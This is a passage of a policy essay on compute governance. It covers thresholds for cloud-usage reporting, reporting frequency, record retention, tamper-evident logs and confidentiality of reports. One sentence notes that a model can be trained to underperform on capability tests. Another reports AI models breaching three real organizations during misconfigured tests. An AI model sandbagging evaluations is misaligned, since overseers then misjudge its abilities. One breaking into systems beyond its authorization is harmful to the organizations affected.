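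This is a serious problem for rules that count only training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the later stages used so little compute. With today's reinforcement learning, a developer following their advice could leave out a substantial part of the compute. The problem is less serious for reports from cloud providers, because a customer's accelerator-hours cover all the work run on the provider's machines, including inference.

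But accelerator-hours help only when the worrying use is large. If one user of a public chatbot spends a weekend getting it to plan a cyberattack, the extra computing will be too small to notice in the AI company's monthly total. To find that user, someone would have to monitor individual requests, which Ansari notes affects people's privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. He finds that 15 of the 20 inference-stage measures he examined already have some technical basis in commercial products, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

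### Harmful systems that need little compute

Some dangerous models are small. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as models that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth as much training compute as general-purpose models. The executive order tried to cover them with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

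That threshold would be a poor trigger for usage reports. A customer could reach it in a month with 100 H100s at 40 percent utilization, for about $126,000 at $1.80 per GPU-hour. Many startups and university groups spend that much, and a provider can't see whether their data are genomes or photos, so it would have to report nearly all of them or ask each one what it was doing. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, because data quality matters much more there and researchers have less evidence that bigger models are reliably better.

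Egan and Heim would leave small harmful models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on particular groups. That is probably right, but it means a government shouldn't treat a lack of large customers as evidence of safety.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute only needs to identify models that deserve a closer look. In the scheme that Heim and Koessler propose, a model that crosses the threshold is tested for what it can do, and the results determine which safety measures the developer must take. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their risks, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers compute most useful as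 an initial measure.

Tests of a model's abilities are a worse trigger for reports than training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose. A cloud provider also can't run the tests without access to the customer's model.

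A first filter still misses harmful small models, which never reach the tests. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but also more harmless ones. Including a harmless customer in a provider's report creates fairly little work, perhaps a form and a phone call, which favors a somewhat low threshold, though not one as low as 10^23.

### Updating the threshold

The other common reply is that governments can change the threshold. The European Commission can update the EU's without a full vote of Parliament, and Heim and Koessler think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a change is needed. The Commission has been much slower. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely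 to pass the threshold within months.

It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. As training becomes more efficient, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with the same abilities. But efficiency also lets more companies train such models, and cheaper chips let more companies reach any given number of FLOP, so a lower threshold could soon cover startups and academics. Heim and Koessler note that this is an argument for raising the threshold, though that would mean accepting more risk. Better defenses against misuse would also justify a higher threshold.

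*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines thresholds that move automatically. For example, a regulator might cover any model trained over the next three months with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. If the largest had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A moving threshold keeps the focus on leading developers without a political fight over every update. However, the regulator has to know how much compute the largest model took, which its developer may not have published.

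A moving threshold also stops covering training runs of a size it once covered. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, a run that matches today's largest will fall below the one-tenth threshold in about 20 months, even though better methods will by then allow a run of that size to produce a more capable model. This is fine if a government wants to be warned about abilities nobody has seen before. But if it already knows that a certain level of ability is dangerous, it needs a threshold that falls over time, and it will eventually have to replace compute with another trigger.

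The dispute matters less for some other uses of the reports. A ministry that wants to know whether universities can get enough chips only needs the provider to count compute correctly, as does an export-control agency that has capped how much a foreign company may rent. This is true whether or not 10^26 FLOP is more dangerous than 10^25.

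## How often should reports be filed?

A report that a customer has crossed a threshold is useful as a warning only if it arrives while the government can still intervene. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s and runs them at 40 percent utilization. Together they perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^26 FLOP in just over 29 days. A training run that starts on January 1 would end on January 30, two months before the end of the quarter. A government that relied on quarterly reports would learn about the model after it was finished, and possibly after the developer had released it.

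A ministry that only wants to count the country's chips doesn't have this problem. A yearly report would be fine.

### How late would each report arrive?

The table compares six schedules for the same run, with periodic reports due 15 days after each period ends. The costs are rough judgments, since no government has collected reports like these regularly.

| Schedule | When the government hears of the run | Cost | Purpose it suits |
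|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 350 days after it ends | Very low | National statistics |
| Quarterly | 75 days after it ends | Low | Capacity trends; checking developers' declarations afterwards |
| Monthly | 16 days after it ends | Fairly low, if it follows the billing cycle | Caps on a foreign customer's total use |
| Within 15 days of an event | Halfway through, if the event is the allocation of the chips | Few filings, but the provider must watch for the event | Warning of large runs |
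| Advance notice | Before it starts | Low for the provider; the developer has to share its plans | Tests or approval before training |
| Continuous feed | Almost immediately | High for both sides | Agreements between parties that distrust each other |

A January 1 start is the worst case for quarterly reports. If the same run started on March 1, the government would hear of it 16 days after it ended. A customer that wanted to avoid attention could therefore start its run just after a quarter begins, which is one argument for shorter reporting periods.

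The filing deadline can matter as much as the length of the reporting period. If the run starts on January 15, it ends on February 13, so a report on January's use due on February 15 arrives two days too late. If the report were due on the first business day of the month, as BIS requires for chip shipments, the government would have nearly two weeks left to act.

The due date of a 15-day report depends heavily on which event starts the 15-day period. If the period starts when the chips are allocated on January 1, the report is due on January 16, with about half the run still to go. If it starts when the customer passes 10^26 FLOP, the report is due on February 14, only a day before the monthly one. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would make the report much earlier, because the customer would pass it after three days and the government would receive the report by January 18.

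Slower runs are easier to catch. With 25,000 H100s, the customer would need 117 days, so even a quarterly report would arrive before the run ended. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months, and monthly reports would be adequate for most projects of that kind. But faster chips may soon require more frequent reports. At the same utilization, 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s would finish the original run in about 13 days.

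Moving from quarterly to monthly reports should cost providers little once they have the software, because they generally bill customers every month. Paying staff to check unusual figures and answer officials' questions probably costs more.

### Notice before a run starts

If a customer had to give 30 days' notice, the government would learn of the January run at the beginning of December. It could ask how the developer planned to test the model and protect its weights, and require changes before the developer spent any money on training.

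A cloud provider can't give this notice from its own records, because only the customer knows what it intends to run. The January 2024 draft would have required providers to ask customers for a run's expected start and end dates. Fist (2024) argues in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that billing information still reveals a lot, since a customer with 20,000 networked H100s is probably not hosting a blog. However, such a customer could be hosting a chatbot, and a customer that wants to hide a training run can claim to be doing so.

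Customers may also lie about who they are. Fist points out that anyone who can afford a leading training run can also afford shell companies and fake identification.

A later usage report makes some of these lies riskier. Suppose the customer declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the real size. At the expected speed, that run should end on January 15. If the customer still has all 100,000 chips working steadily on January 25, the provider has a good reason to ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, since training runs crash and restart, and developers change their plans. A customer that lies about the purpose from the start, for example by claiming to run a chatbot, is harder to catch this way, because a real chatbot can keep the chips busy indefinitely.

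A provider's report of the booking alone would tell the government less, but it would not depend on the customer's honesty about its plans.

### What happened when banks had to report

American banks have sent the government two kinds of report for decades. They must report within 15 days any cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. They must also report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more, within 30 days of noticing the suspicious facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. In urgent cases they are supposed to phone law enforcement as well.

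The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in that year, or about 72,000 a day. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget provided for 350 staff at the agency. To read every report, each of them would have to read about 200 a day, every day of the year.

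Law enforcement agencies open few of the cash reports that banks and other institutions file. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the roughly 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal. In 2023, they opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports, even counting those opened through their own systems.

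Part of the problem is the threshold, which the Treasury set at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. Adjusting it would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO estimates that the higher threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A compute threshold could become outdated much faster, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. A government that chose monthly reports because it expected them to cover 20 customers might end up receiving them for 500.

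It is also hard to find out which reports are useful. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported that a 2022 GAO audit found agencies mostly did not record how they used banks' reports, so FinCEN could not give banks proper feedback. A new compute-reporting office could avoid this with fairly little effort by recording, from the first filing, which reports led an official to act.

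### The case that bank reports are useful

The low percentages make the system look worse than it is. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its data in fiscal 2025, and an archive can be valuable even if some of its reports are never opened.

The best evidence comes from the criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. FinCEN reports that 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing. Of those, 89.3 percent began with a suspicious-activity report and 9.2 percent with a cash report. So about 10 percent of all the investigations began with a suspicious-activity report and about 1 percent with a cash report, even though banks and other filers submit more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious-activity reports.

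But 66.8 percent of the investigations had a main subject who appeared in a cash report. Investigators seem to rarely start from these reports and mostly look them up once they have a name. If so, the government gains little from getting routine reports quickly, as long as they are there when an investigator searches.

Higher thresholds would also remove some reports that investigators use. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in nearly half of these investigations, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000. Many of the same people also appeared in suspicious-activity reports, so the cash reports may not have been necessary, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that unread reports are worthless.

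The Treasury seems to want fewer reports from banks. Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel on September 15, 2026, that the administration was moving to relax the reporting requirements, according to Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*. The Treasury may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Doing the same for compute would work badly, because the customers most capable of training a leading model are often the ones their cloud providers know best.

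### Where the comparison with banks fails

The technology newsletter Interconnected contrasts the more than 4,000 American banks with the handful of cloud companies that matter for AI. If ten providers each reported 50 large customers every month, the government would receive 6,000 reports a year. FinCEN gets that many in about two hours. A small office could read all 6,000, so the bank audits are a weak argument against monthly reports on large customers.

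Even a few providers can file a lot of reports. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, the ten largest filers sent more than two million suspicious-activity reports that year, about 45 percent of the total. Ten cloud companies could also send an agency more reports than it can review if the reporting threshold were low or their software flagged every odd workload.

A quick report is more useful for a training run than for a cash deposit. A training run goes on for weeks, so the provider can still cut off access after reporting it, whereas a deposit is already over when the bank reports it.

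A better comparison may be FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud recover money before the thieves move it out of reach. In fiscal 2025 it handled only 392 referrals, involving about $363 million, and its partners froze half of the money. The program works quickly because it is small and its partners have the power to freeze accounts. A government with no legal power to pause a training run would gain less from a prompt report, but it could still question the developer before the product launched.

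### Should governments get a live feed?

With a continuous feed of customers' accelerator use, officials could notice a sudden jump the same day, and a developer could not finish a training run before any of it was reported. Each side in an agreement to limit training would also have less reason to fear that the other was already a month ahead.

One drawback of frequent reporting is that it produces more false alarms. Suppose 500 customers are large enough to monitor, and each check wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Monthly checks would produce 60 false alarms a year, daily checks about 1,800, and hourly checks nearly 44,000. Many would concern the same few customers, so there would be fewer separate inquiries, but someone would have to confirm which alarms were related. The agency could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but it would lose some of the speed gained by checking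 more often.

It would also need people who understood the data and could respond at night and on weekends. If staff looked at the feed once a month, they would get about as much warning as from a monthly report. Many investigators at the 464 agencies that search FinCEN's data through its own tool need only a name to start. An official looking at accelerator-hours, however, has to know what is normal for a particular customer, and a new office would take time to learn this.

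The security risk of live reporting is harder to fix with more staff. An intruder in a live feed could see which cluster is probably training a laboratory's newest model and try to steal the weights or disrupt the run, whereas stolen quarterly reports would show only what the laboratory was doing months earlier. The connection between the provider and the government would also give hackers another way into both. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they would limit it to large-scale use partly for that reason.

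A live feed wouldn't necessarily be more reliable, either. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress.

Providers can deliver much of the benefit of a feed without one by monitoring customers themselves, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. Interconnected suggests constantly comparing customer lists with the government's lists of sanctioned and restricted organizations, and automatically reporting any unknown customer that suddenly starts using AI chips. The second trigger is far too broad because it would cover every new startup, but a version limited to unknown customers using thousands of chips might be useful. The government would have to trust the provider, which is reasonable for an ordinary domestic rule but much less so for a treaty between rivals.

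### Schedules for international agreements

Supporters of AI treaties usually want reports as one part of a much stricter system. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), five included compute usage reporting, four required an authority's approval before training, and seven included on-site inspectors. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining cloud providers' reports with routine inspections or "challenge" inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects another.

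*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more specific about timing. This draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and use different schedules for different facts:

- Each country would give an international body a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, and update it at least every 90 days.
- It would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval.
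- It would report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it started, including the code, the data and the expected number of FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing.

The slow schedule for the register makes sense because large clusters rarely move, and the 14-day notice covers any moves between reports. Training needs a different approach because the compute limits are low. The 100,000 H100s in the January example would pass 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes and break the treaty's absolute limit in seven hours, so even a daily report could arrive too late.

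The draft therefore relies on prior approval and allows the international body to monitor runs in progress. These requirements are far more intrusive than any usage report. Its proponents acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. A quarterly register of clusters could be one such measure, since it would not reveal what anyone was training.

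## How long should usage records be kept, and by whom?

Governments will sometimes have questions about work that finished months or years ago, even if they get reports on time, and they can answer them only if someone has kept the records. But old records can leak, and detailed ones reveal a lot about the customer. A sensible compromise is to keep second-by-second chip readings for about a month and monthly totals for about five years, with the provider storing most of the data.

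### What old records are for

The most basic use of stored records is to add up the computation in a long training run. A customer with 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization needs about 292 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A provider that deleted its totals after 180 days could never count more than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP for this customer, so it would never detect the crossing. Providers need to keep totals for at least as long as the period over which the law counts use, plus some time for an auditor to check them.

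Old records also help investigators trace ownership. Companies merge, change their names and move abroad, and it may take years to find out who controlled one. For example, two start-ups might each use 40 million H100-hours in 2027, which together would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If an investigator learned in 2029 that the same person had controlled both, they would need both totals and a record of who owned the start-ups in 2027 to show that one person had controlled that much computing. Providers should therefore keep dated versions of ownership records instead of overwriting the owner's name whenever a company is sold.

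Egan and Heim also propose that providers record when they refuse to supply compute above the threshold. These records could help if a rejected customer came back under another name.

Some problems are discovered months after they occur. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Those cases involved the developer's own logs rather than a cloud provider's usage records, but an investigator who needed usage records could face a similar delay.

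Heim and colleagues want providers' records to help establish where a fault arose and who is liable for it. They think these records matter most when someone may have used compute unlawfully, because the developer may not have kept adequate ones.

### How long do comparable laws require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Period of retention* (1996), a section of the US export regulations, requires companies to keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known later transfer or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a supplier ships chips in 2026 and learns that the buyer sent them to another country in 2029, it has to keep its records until 2034. Once BIS or another agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission, even after the five years are up.

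This duty covers only records that the export regulations already require. That probably excludes most cloud usage logs, because BIS long advised that providing computing capacity was outside the regulations. The November 2026 rule extends the duty somewhat by requiring chip suppliers to keep records of the checks that data centers run on their customers. In 2031, BIS should therefore be able to find out who a Malaysian data center's customers were, but perhaps not how many accelerator-hours they used, because the rule doesn't require anyone to count those hours.

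In the January 2024 draft for cloud providers, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a shorter period of two years after a customer closed an account or last used it. It considered this necessary for law enforcement to get information about accounts suspected of hacking. Hackers can destroy the evidence on their rented machines before moving on, but not the provider's records.

But the draft's two-year rule didn't cover the records needed to measure compute. The list in AGORA's copy consists of the customer's identifying information, such as a credit card number, and the steps the provider took to verify it. A provider could have followed the rule and still immediately deleted its record of how many chips a customer rented.

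Two years was also much shorter than the time allowed for bringing a case. Violations of the draft would have fallen under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and in April 2024 Congress extended the time limit for cases under that act from five years to ten.

Banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The Treasury's regulations let them discard their notes on how they verified the customer's identity once the notes are five years old, even if the account is still open.

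The five-year retention period for each monthly usage total should run from the month it covers. Counting from the account's closure makes sense for ownership records, but for usage it would make providers keep old data too long. If a laboratory stayed with one provider for 15 years, its oldest usage records would be 20 years old before the provider could delete them.

All these American rules set a minimum period and no maximum. A European Union law set both for telephone and internet records, but the EU's highest court struck it down.

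### Digital Rights Ireland and later rulings

The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required member states to make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when, from where and with what equipment, but not what they said. On April 8, 2014, the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

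The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help. It objected mainly that the directive affected practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime. The directive also didn't require a court or independent body to approve officials' access to the data beforehand. It allowed the same retention period of six months to two years for every kind of data, regardless of how useful each kind was. It let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data, and it didn't ensure that they would store the data within the EU or irreversibly destroy it when the retention period ended.

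Several countries kept similar national laws, so more cases followed. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled that governments could not require blanket retention to fight crime, but could require targeted retention to fight serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it set out what was still possible:

- A government facing a genuine and serious threat to national security can order blanket retention for a limited time, if a court or independent body can review the order.
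- To fight serious crime, it can require retention for particular groups of people or places, and can order companies to preserve data they already have.
- Companies can keep basic identity data on all their users, and the internet addresses from which users connect, though the addresses only for a limited period.

A shorter period doesn't make blanket retention lawful. Germany required companies to keep most communications records for only ten weeks and location data for four, and the EU Court of Justice still rejected the law in *SpaceNet* (2022). The court has been more lenient about IP addresses. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case (2024), it allowed companies to be required to keep them even for investigating minor offenses, as long as they were stored separately from other data that could reveal people's private lives.

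These cases concern communications companies, and it's unclear how far they apply to cloud billing. Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and usually put fewer limits on data about companies. Monthly accelerator totals for 50 AI companies would be very different from a record of everyone's phone calls. The January 2024 draft is harder to distinguish from these cases, because it would have required providers to keep the internet addresses and access times of every foreign customer, including individuals who rented a single small server.

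The court criticized applying one retention period to all data, and avoiding this also makes practical sense for usage records. A monthly total may be useful years later, while a chip's temperature at a given minute almost never will be.

### Provider, government or third party?

If the provider stores the records and discloses them on request, nobody has to copy most of the data. A hacker who breaks into one provider gets only that provider's records. But the provider could alter or delete records to protect an important customer, or itself if it also develops AI. A small provider could go bankrupt and lose them. Access may be slow, especially if the provider is abroad and doesn't want to cooperate.

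A government database is faster to search, and a provider can't secretly change what it has already sent. But one break-in could expose every provider's customers. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, so a government office won't necessarily protect the data better than a large cloud company. Officials could also alter the records or use them for purposes unrelated to AI.

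An independent third party would have less reason to tamper with the records than the provider or the government. It could hold encrypted copies while the provider kept the keys, so a break-in at the third party alone would reveal very little. However, investigators would then need both organizations to cooperate, which would take longer, and someone would have to pay for the service. This arrangement might be worthwhile under a treaty whose members don't trust each other's providers, but it seems excessive for a domestic rule.

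The United States faced a similar choice over telephone records. In 2013, a presidential review group recommended that the National Security Agency stop storing them in bulk and leave them with phone companies or a private third party. Congress chose the phone companies in 2015 and required the agency to get a court's approval to request records. This arrangement did not prevent mistakes when companies handed records over. In 2018, the agency announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new system, because some companies had sent records it had no authority to receive.

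The best arrangement is probably to split usage records among several parties. The government will already have the monthly totals if providers report them, and the provider can keep the more detailed records. A third party could hold a much smaller fingerprint of each log, which would expose later tampering.

### A schedule that deletes detailed data first

The table shows a possible schedule for a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. It assumes that each reading takes four bytes before compression, that each server changes hands about once a day, and that the cluster has 500 customers.

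| Record | Kept for | New data | Amount stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine readings per chip every second | 30 days | 311 GB a day | 9.3 TB |
| Hourly averages of those readings | 1 year | 86 MB a day | 32 GB |
| Allocation log showing who had which servers, and when | 2 years | 2.5 MB a day | 1.8 GB |
| Monthly totals by customer | 5 years | 0.5 MB a month | 30 MB |

Dated ownership records would follow the banks' rule of five years after the account closes.

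The reason to delete the readings is that a thief, or an overly curious official, could reconstruct years of a laboratory's work from them. Cost isn't a good reason. Five years of readings would come to about 568 TB, which would cost about $11,400 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge for ordinary storage. At $1.80 per H100-hour, the cluster earns that much in less than four minutes.

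The schedule handles the earlier examples fairly well. Five years of monthly totals would cover the 292-day run. They would also show the two start-ups' combined use, as long as the provider had kept the old ownership records. If a company discovered in July that someone had attacked it from a rented server in April, the provider could identify the customer from the allocation log. The detailed readings from April would be gone, but they wouldn't have shown what the software was doing.

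Hourly averages are less useful for settling disputes about what kind of job a customer ran. A regulator might suspect in October that a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot in March was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used 30 seconds of readings taken once a second, and hourly averages may smooth away the patterns it relies on.

The provider could solve this with little storage by keeping one randomly chosen 30-second sample per chip per day for a year. The samples would add 108 MB a day, or about 39 GB a year. If a customer trained a model for two hours a day, about a twelfth of the samples would come from those hours. Investigators could also search the samples for disguises that researchers discovered after the samples were taken, which was the main argument for keeping all the raw data. The provider should choose the sample times after the readings are made,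 so that customers can't avoid them.

The schedule also needs a way to stop deletion when an investigation begins. BIS's rule against destroying requested records does this, but it has no time limit, so an informal request could keep data in storage for years. By contrast, the US Stored Communications Act lets the government order a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the government seeks a court order or other legal authority. A request to preserve chip readings would have to arrive within 30 days, before the provider deleted them.

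These periods would have to be maximums as well as minimums. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically keep records for as long as regulations or business needs require. Without a maximum, a provider could meet a 30-day minimum and still keep every reading for years in case its engineers want it.

A maximum creates problems too. The two-year limit for allocation logs would prevent investigators from tracing a server used in an attack three years earlier. The limit is a rough guess at the right balance, and a government should adjust it once it knows how old the records that investigators request are.

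### Showing that nobody changed a log

An investigator who receives a two-year-old log needs to know whether someone has edited it. The provider can prove that nobody has with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character string from a file of any size. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same string.

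The procedure is simple:

1. Every night, the provider calculates the hash of that day's log.
2. It publishes the hash, or sends it to a regulator or third party, and keeps the log itself.
3. If an investigator later obtains the log, they calculate its hash again and compare it with the published one.

If a daily log's hash matches the one recorded that night, the log hasn't changed since. If the hashes differ, someone has changed the log or sent the wrong file. Five years of daily hashes take up less than 60 kilobytes, and a thief couldn't reconstruct the logs from them.

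The provider must not be able to replace the published hash later. In 1995, the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. Changing a printed hash was almost impossible because the newspaper was so widely distributed. Sending each hash to several regulators would also work. If the provider includes the previous day's hash in each new log, it can't quietly remove a day from the middle of the series.

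A hash alone doesn't conceal a very short record. A customer's monthly total on this cluster can't be more than about 74 million accelerator-hours, so a competitor could hash every possible total on a laptop within minutes and see which one matched. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeps the number secret until an investigator needs to check the record.

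Hashing the whole day's log at once would also force the provider to show an investigator every customer's data to prove that one customer's data was genuine. The provider can avoid this with a Merkle tree. It hashes each customer's records separately, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash is left to publish. With 500 customers, the investigator needs one customer's records and nine other hashes to check those records against the published hash.

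A matching hash doesn't show that the log was accurate in the first place. If a provider records 5,000 chips when the customer had 10,000, the hash will still match. A hash also can't recover a log that the provider claims to have lost, so the law would need a penalty for losing one.

If the provider deletes the readings after 30 days, an investigator can still check that nobody has changed the hourly averages, but can't recalculate them. An auditor would therefore need to recalculate a few randomly chosen averages each month, before the provider deletes the readings behind them.

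## Who may see the reports, and how are trade secrets protected?

Competitors and investors would pay for the monthly totals that a provider would keep for five years, even though the totals contain no code or training data. Suppose a laboratory normally uses 10 million H100-hours a month, uses 60 million a month from March to May, and drops back to 10 million in June. A rival could guess that a training run had just ended. The extra 150 million hours come to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, which indicates the size of the new model. If the laboratory usually tests its models for three months, the rival would expect a launch around the end of August and could move its own launch earlier.

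The figures also reveal information about the provider's business. If a provider has 200,000 accelerators and reports 86 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, about 80,000 of them are idle on average, and a customer who knew that could push for a discount. Someone with the figures could also roughly estimate the provider's revenue before it publishes its results by multiplying the hours by the rental price.

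A startup's usage figures show how fast it is growing. Use that rises 20 percent a month roughly triples in six months, and an investor who saw the figures could check the founders' claims against them. Clues to a launch date lose their value once the launch happens, but a startup's growth record may interest a buyer for years.

### Providers that compete with their customers

Customers may have most reason to fear their own cloud provider seeing the reports. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and all three develop or fund AI models that compete with their customers' models. By 2025, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google's parent company at least $2 billion.

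In 2023, when the White House was drafting Executive Order 14110, Semafor described a problem with reporting. If a promising startup rented computing power from Microsoft to build a competitor to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to report the startup to the government despite being a major investor in OpenAI.

Microsoft already knows how many chips a startup rents from it, because it bills the startup. But a reporting duty could give Microsoft more information and more power. Under the January 2024 draft, it would have had to find out when a foreign customer's training run would start and end. And if a rule let providers decide which customers looked suspicious, Microsoft could be quicker to report a rival than a partner. A trigger based on billed accelerator-hours would leave less room for such favoritism.

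Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large provider gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply a big AI partner. He also reports complaints that Amazon's cloud business copies its customers' products. Both suggest that customers have reason to worry, though neither is evidence that a provider passed billing records to its own model developers.

Ramzanali recommends a federal law requiring structural separation, which would address the cause of the conflict. A much smaller step would be to forbid the staff who prepare usage reports from sharing them with the company's AI developers or investment team, as banks restrict what their advisers may tell their traders.

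The November 2026 rule creates a similar problem with chip sellers, because data centers have to tell the sellers about their customer checks. Nvidia has its own cloud business and has invested in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius. If Nvidia sells directly to a competing data center, it may learn who that data center's customers are. The confidentiality laws described below mostly restrict government officials, so the data center would have to protect itself by contract.

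### What US law promises companies that report

The protection depends on which law the government uses to collect the report. In the Federal Register notice for the September 2024 draft, BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The act's confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, forbids officials to publish or disclose information if the president considers it confidential or the company that supplied it asked for confidentiality. The president can override this by determining that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

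The Export Control Reform Act covers the reports and license applications under the November 2026 rule. Its confidentiality provisions, in the U.S. Code section titled *Enforcement*, apply to information from license applications, reporting duties and investigations. The government must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that releasing it is in the national interest. A company might struggle to challenge that decision because the Act exempts most export-control functions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies.

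In a case published by Justia, the Commerce Department interpreted the previous export law so strictly that it refused to release even the names of companies that held export licenses. It argued that someone could combine the names with other available information to learn competitively significant facts.

A third law, the Trade Secrets Act, applies to federal officials regardless of which program collected the data. The act, titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to disclose a company's trade secrets, operations or confidential statistical data without legal authority. An official who breaks this law must be fired and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

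The act covers federal employees and a few other groups, but it doesn't mention ordinary contractors, who might well run the database. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the act, so an official who leaked a laboratory's plans might go to prison without the laboratory receiving any compensation.

### Could a journalist request the reports?

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Reports filed under export-control law are exempt, so a journalist who asked for them would normally get nothing. The release of reports collected under other laws might depend on the act's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information. Reports under the January 2024 draft, which relied on emergency powers, would probably have been in this second group.

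From 1974, courts generally asked whether releasing information a company had been required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned this test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from the food-stamp program every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts.

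A grocery trade group took over the appeal and won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority found that 1960s dictionaries defined "confidential" as private or secret, with no mention of harm. Information therefore counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, would have also required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

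This makes a big difference for old usage reports. Under the 1974 test, an agency would have struggled to show that releasing four-year-old figures for accelerator-hours could still hurt anyone. Now the age of the figures hardly matters as long as the company has kept them private. *Food Marketing Institute*, a post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, said the ruling had "radically altered" the exemption.

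The Court left open whether the government's assurance of confidentiality is required. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it anyway, and adds that an assurance can be implied, for instance if an agency has long kept similar information secret. Under the same guidance, if an agency tells companies beforehand that it will publish certain information, that information is no longer confidential once they submit it. A reporting rule could therefore list which totals the government intends to publish and when.

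### Other agencies, the courts and Congress

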